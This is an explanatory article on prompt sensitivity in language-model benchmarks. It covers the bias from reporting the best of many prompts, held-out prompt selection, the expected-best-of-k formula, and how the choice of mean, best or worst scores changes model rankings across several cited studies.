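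To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leaders' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias comes from chance rather than from memorised answers, so keeping the tasks secret would not remove it. Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

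Their method needs only a table of results by task, so an evaluator could apply it to a table that lists prompts instead of models. The bias is most severe when many candidates perform almost equally well, as rewordings of the same instruction often do.

### Making extremes comparable

The most direct remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it on another:

1. Split the items at random into two halves.
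2. Run every prompt on the first half and pick the one with the highest score.
3. Score that prompt on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two held-out scores.

On average, the result can't exceed the best prompt's true score, because the evaluator will sometimes pick a worse prompt. The ordinary maximum is, on average, at least as high as that true score, so reporting both gives a rough range for it. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that no method of estimating the highest true mean is unbiased in every case.

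The same procedure works for MinP if the evaluator picks the lowest-scoring prompt. It doesn't work for item-level extremes, because each item has its own best and worst wording. The evaluator can instead pick the worst wording of each item from one set of runs and score it with fresh runs. For a model with a 0.70 chance of answering each item correctly under every wording, this would correctly give an expected score of 0.70, while taking the worst of five single runs would give 0.17.

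Trying the same number of prompts on each model also helps, and in the simulated contest it brought A's share of wins back to about half. But luck still has more effect on scores near 50%. If wording has no effect and all 100 items are equally hard, trying 20 prompts raises the expected best score by about 0.09 for a model with 0.50 accuracy and by about 0.05 for a model with 0.90 accuracy. Held-out scoring is therefore still necessary.

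Averaging repeated runs also helps, but it reduces only some kinds of variation. Messing distinguishes random variation, which shrinks as evaluators average over more items, prompts and runs, from the effects of fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method. An evaluator can't tell from a hundred runs at one temperature how the best prompt would do at another, and so has to report those choices or vary them too.

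When an optimiser writes the prompts, the evaluator would ideally repeat the whole search. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity to estimate as the expected score on new items of the prompt that the tuning procedure returns with a given budget.

### The expected best of k prompts

Two evaluators who tried different numbers of prompts can still compare their results if they convert them to the same number. Suppose one has scored $n$ prompts and wants to know the best score that someone could expect from trying $k$ of them at random. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $S_{(1)}, \dots, S_{(n)}$, the answer is

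$$\mathrm{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, S_{(i)}$$

The denominator is the number of sets of $k$ prompts. The numerator is the number of those sets in which prompt $i$ is the best, because the other $k-1$ prompts must come from the $i-1$ below it.

Model A's sorted scores are 0.40, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.90. There are ten ways to choose two of the five templates. The lowest score is never the better of a pair, and the others are the better one in 1, 2, 3 and 4 pairs respectively, so

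$$0.1 \times 0.58 + 0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.62 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.724$$

The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Prompts tried | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.720 | 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.736 | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.850 |

The first row is AvgP and the last is MaxP. Model A has the highest MaxP, but a developer who will try four prompts or fewer should expect a better result from model C. The expected worst of $k$ prompts uses the weights in reverse order, which gives model A 0.516 for two prompts. Cao and colleagues made their table with the same calculation, applied separately to each request.

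Researchers developed this approach for searching over the settings used to train a model, rather than over prompts. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) analysed the expected best result out of $n$ training runs. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best score against the search budget. In one of their experiments, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a simple logistic regression did better with budgets of fewer than 10 trials, while a neural network did better with larger ones.

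Their formula differs slightly from the one above because it allows the search to draw the same setting twice. For model A with two tries, it gives 0.703 instead of 0.724. Tang, Lee and colleagues (*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, 2020) proved that the 2019 estimate is too low on average and derived the unbiased weights used here. These weights also suit a fixed list of prompts better, because testing the same prompt twice would not count as two tries.

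Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, found that the unbiased estimate varied more between samples and more often identified the wrong model as better, so they recommended the 2019 version despite its bias. However, they set $k$ equal to $n$ when testing how often each estimate picked the wrong model. In that case, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. In general, it gives the highest score a weight of $k/n$, which is 10% when an evaluator measures 100 prompts and reports the expected best of 10.

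A large $k$ also makes the uncertainty hard to measure. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 training runs, standard bootstrap intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The formula can't estimate the best score among more prompts than the evaluator has measured.

The formula corrects for the number of prompts but not for luck in their scores. To correct for both, an evaluator can rank the prompts by their scores on half of the items, give each prompt the weight for its rank, and apply those weights to the scores on the other half. The result estimates the score a developer would get by trying $k$ prompts on the first half, keeping the best, and using it on new items.

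## How often the choice of statistic changes the ranking

If the mean, best and worst scores all put models in the same order, someone who only wants to pick a model can ignore the argument over statistics. Many studies report that prompts change rankings, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Two invented models, each tested with two prompts, show the difference:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Best | Worst |
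|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

D ranks first on prompt 1, and E ranks first on prompt 2. An evaluator who had used only prompt 2 would see the order change on switching to the mean. But D ranks first by mean, best and worst score, so the choice between these summaries, or *aggregates*, makes no difference here. Evaluators have reason to test with several prompts when the ranking from a single prompt differs from that of another prompt or an aggregate. The choice of statistic matters only when two aggregates give different rankings, which researchers have measured much less often.

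Two aggregates can't disagree about a pair of models if every prompt ranks the pair the same way. Suppose D beat E with every prompt, and take the $k$ prompts on which D scores lowest. E scores lower still on each of them, so E's $k$-th lowest score must be below D's. This holds for every $k$, so D leads on the minimum, the maximum, every percentile and the mean. (CPS is an exception, because it can fall when a model improves.)

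### From one prompt to another

Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, which took about 6.5 million model answers. For each task, they treated every template as a judge ranking the models, and measured the judges' agreement with Kendall's W. With $m$ templates and $n$ models, add up the ranks that each model gets, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is $S$ divided by the largest value it could have:

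$$W = \frac{S}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)/12}$$

W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten word tasks of LMENTRY, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench. On the 14 tasks with human-written instructions, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.91. In one case, T0pp came first out of 11 models with one template and ninth with another.

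On 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, at least two templates gave rankings with a negative Kendall's tau, which means that more pairs of models switched order than kept it. But 175 templates make more than 15,000 pairs of templates, so the most discordant pair is a poor guide to a typical one. Some of the tests were also very small. The letter task, which has the lowest W, probably has only 26 items, one per letter of the alphabet, since its published accuracies are all multiples of 1/26. With so few items, a few changed answers can easily reorder similar models.

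In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each task before and after a single edit to the prompts, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. The count excluded GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even one swap between neighbours counts as a change. They also measured the size of the changes with the Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement, on which 1 means identical rankings and one swap between neighbours among six models gives 0.94. When the prompts contained no solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, and 0.63 for blank lines around the prompt.

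The top of a ranking can be much steadier than the rest. When Polo and colleagues averaged scores over all the subjects in MMLU, Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first of 15 models with each of 100 templates, so it also leads on the mean, the maximum and every percentile.

In two studies, changing the prompt mainly reordered models whose scores were close. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up citations, compared four models under four prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 swapped places under one prompt, by a margin of 0.001. The order was otherwise the same, although 17.4% of individual verdicts differed from those under the default prompt. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. On the overall score, Kendall's tau between prompts averaged 0.683, which means that about 16% of model pairs changed order between two prompts.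 Some models moved by up to seven places, but these were in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, and the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

Rerunning the same test can also reorder close models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, ran 16 systems three times. The Spearman correlation between rounds was 0.87 to 0.93. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first each time, but GPT-5.5 moved from joint fifth to joint second. Researchers who run each prompt only once could mistake a change in rank this large for an effect of wording.

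### Item difficulty, prompts and chance

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from prompts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the item, $P$ the version of the prompt and $R$ the run. The full split has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathrm{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big]}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]}_{\text{chance}}$$

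Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure for the share due to prompts combines the last two parts. That share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a 0.70 chance of answering each item correctly would get a share of nearly 100%, even if the wording of the prompt had no effect.

Even the share of variation that really comes from prompts may not affect rankings. In the earlier example of four prompts that each miss a different item, all the variation is due to prompts, but every prompt scores 0.75.

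The share also depends on how harsh the edits are. Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the edit added up to ten extra spaces after about one character in ten, and 4.3 points when each word had a 50% chance of containing a typo. Few people make that many typos. Paraphrases, which are closer to how users' requests differ, barely changed its score. GPT-5 was more sensitive to ordinary changes in wording, losing at least 4.5 points on every kind of paraphrase.

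### From one prompt to an aggregate

Mizrahi and colleagues found that, on most of their tasks, the top three models on the benchmark's original instructions were not the top three by average (AvgP) or maximum (MaxP) performance across prompts. For the four OpenAI models, the ranking on the original instructions matched the AvgP ranking on 5 of 10 tasks and the MaxP ranking on 4 of 10.

Later studies report less dramatic changes in ranking. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models and found that their order barely changed when paraphrases replaced the original questions. Prompt optimisation changed the order on most of the benchmarks that Aali and colleagues used, but o3 Mini had the best average rank before and after. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen showed that developers can also move a model up a leaderboard by picking favourable prompts. These results are evidence against relying on one arbitrary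 prompt, but they don't establish which aggregate an evaluator should use instead.

### From one aggregate to another

The best-known disagreement between aggregates comes from LMENTRY's rhyming task, where Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place by MaxP despite AvgP scores of only 0.17 and 0.15. Across LMENTRY, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 by MaxP but tended to trail by AvgP, because they did extremely badly on many of the paraphrases. They don't report how often the two statistics disagree overall.

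The development tests for the Italian benchmark allow a direct count, because Magnini and colleagues published the score of each of six small models on each prompt. The table compares the rankings on five tasks, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Task | Leader by AvgP | Leader by MaxP | Leader by MinP | Tau, AvgP and MaxP | Tau, AvgP and MinP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | LLM-5 | LLM-5 | LLM-5 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
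| Sentiment | LLM-5 | LLM-6 | LLM-2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | LLM-5 | LLM-5 | LLM-5 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| University admission tests | LLM-5 | LLM-5 | LLM-5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Finding names | LLM-4 | LLM-6 | LLM-4 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The same model ranked first by all three statistics on three of the five tasks, but on sentiment each statistic gave a different leader. Even when the leader is the same, lower ranks can change a lot. On hate speech, LLM-6 came second by MaxP and last by AvgP. It scored 66.2 on its best template but only 0.3 and 2.4 on two others.

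Most of this disagreement disappears when the prompts contain solved examples. On the first four tasks, the average tau between AvgP and MaxP rises from 0.53 to 0.93, and the same model then ranks first under both statistics every time. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which uses its own measure of sensitivity rather than accuracy, also found that a single example reduces sensitivity substantially. In that study sensitivity fell as models in a series got larger, whereas Romanou and colleagues argue that scale alone doesn't remove it.

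*Brittlebench* makes a similar comparison possible for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues give each model's accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, for the original prompts and 15 edited versions. The mean, best and worst of these 16 scores are, in percent:

| Model | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 79.7 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 72.2 |
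| Qwen3 8B | 76.2 | 78.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.5 | 76.1 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 70.2 | 74.8 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.8 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 46.7 | 21.9 |

The first two places never change. Switching from the mean to the best score swaps the two 70B Llama models, and switching to the worst score moves Qwen3 8B from third to fifth. Of the 28 pairs of models, one is ordered differently by the mean and the best score, and two by the mean and the worst score. Qwen3 8B falls because of a single edit, which puts five quotation marks before and after the prompt. Without that edit, its worst score would be 70.0 and it would stay third. The choice of statistic therefore matters for this model only if someone will send it such prompts. Averaging over six benchmarks also smooths the scores, so the rankings may differ more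 on a single benchmark.

For newer models, the closest comparison uses repeated runs instead of different prompts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave agents three attempts at AI research and engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had both the highest average score (0.739) and the highest best score (0.790). On graphics-chip programming tasks, Opus 4.7 still had the highest average, but GPT-5.5 had the highest best score. The gap between the top and bottom models was 0.237 for average scores but only 0.122 for best scores, so a leaderboard of best scores would make the weaker models look closer to the leader than they usually are.

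### How much of this comes from grading

Hua and colleagues, who attribute most prompt sensitivity to rigid grading, also checked how much the grading method affects rankings. The figures are average Spearman correlations between templates, for the same four models in each row:

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Language model as grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
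| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |

On MATH, where the rigid method already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with both grading methods. Better grading helps, but results on GPQA-Diamond still differ a good deal between templates.

The argument also casts doubt on the rhyming example. Many of that task's templates ask which of two words rhymes with a third, so picking at random would earn about 0.50. An average of 0.17 is far below that, which suggests that many replies failed because the scoring program couldn't read them, not because the model picked the wrong word. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, went from 0.08 to 0.85 on this task when Mizrahi and colleagues changed a comma to a colon.

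*Brittlebench* may have the same problem, because it counts an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular tag. With solved examples and added quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7%, well below the score expected from guessing. A reply that software can't parse should count as a failure if software will read the replies, but not if a person will.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested the artefact argument on pairs of models. They gave six open models five wordings of each question and measured how far the gap between two models' accuracies moved from one wording to another. With $D_{ab}(w)$ for the gap between models $a$ and $b$ under wording $w$, this is

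$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w)$$

If $S_{ab}$ is zero, one model leads by the same margin under every wording, so the mean, best and worst scores all show that margin. On questions about graphs (networks of points and links), the first scoring method took the most probable option letter at the start of the reply, and the second read the letter after a line marked for the answer. Switching to the second method reduced $S_{ab}$ for 36 of 45 comparisons, and the median fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The same change made almost no difference on questions about molecules and music, so rigid scoring explains most of the instability on the graph questions but very little on the other two kinds.

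They also found a source of instability that better grading can't remove. When models could use software tools, the prompt's wording often affected whether they did. Qwen3-8B, asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, called the right tool and answered correctly under four wordings, but under the fifth it counted by itself and got the answer wrong. The median $S_{ab}$ on molecules was 0.17 when models decided whether to call the tools, and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the tools' reports.

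When a language model grades the answers, the wording of its prompt can also change the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the grader's instructions in five ways and compared four models. When the grader judged whether answers to reading-comprehension questions were correct, tau between the resulting rankings averaged only 0.18, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Polo and colleagues earlier found that rewording a grader's prompt changed the order of four similar models in 36% of templates. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a second grading model, and human verdicts closely matched the grader's, so their scores seem sound. An evaluator who adopts their method should still check the grader's prompt against human verdicts.

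### When the spread shrinks

If better grading makes a model's template scores more alike, its AvgP, MaxP and MinP must move closer together. Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results show how this affects rankings. Across 12 templates, Gemma-2 averaged 0.903 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and Qwen2 averaged 0.859 with a standard deviation of 0.006. None of 12 scores can be more than about 3.3 standard deviations from their mean, so Gemma-2's worst score was at least 0.887 and Qwen2's best was at most 0.879. Gemma-2 therefore leads under every template, whether the mean, best or worst score is reported. Llama-3.1 and Ministral averaged 0.826 and 0.835 with standard deviations of about 0.010, so their order could still depend on the statistic.

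Item-level scores don't have to converge in this way, because individual answers can change while the template scores stay the same. When people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, Gemma-2's results were the same under all 12 templates on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The gap between its item-level best and worst cases was therefore 14 points on ARC-Challenge and 48 on GPQA-Diamond. Even with perfect grading, a company that promises a right answer to every wording could still rank two models differently from one that uses the average.

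### What nobody has measured yet

None of the 2026 studies described here reports how often the mean, a low percentile and the maximum over many prompts rank different current frontier models first. *HALLMARK* used four prompts and *MÖVE* three, too few for a 5th percentile to differ from the minimum. *Beyond Final Scores* compares two aggregates, but over repeated runs rather than prompts. The evidence from *Brittlebench* covers two commercial models from 2025, each run once per prompt, and includes several prompt edits that few users would make.

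A useful study would test five or more current models on at least 59 natural prompt wordings, run each wording several times, and score the answers with a grader checked against human judgments. For each pair of statistics, it would count how many pairs of models change order from one to the other, and compare that with how many change order when the same prompts are rerun.
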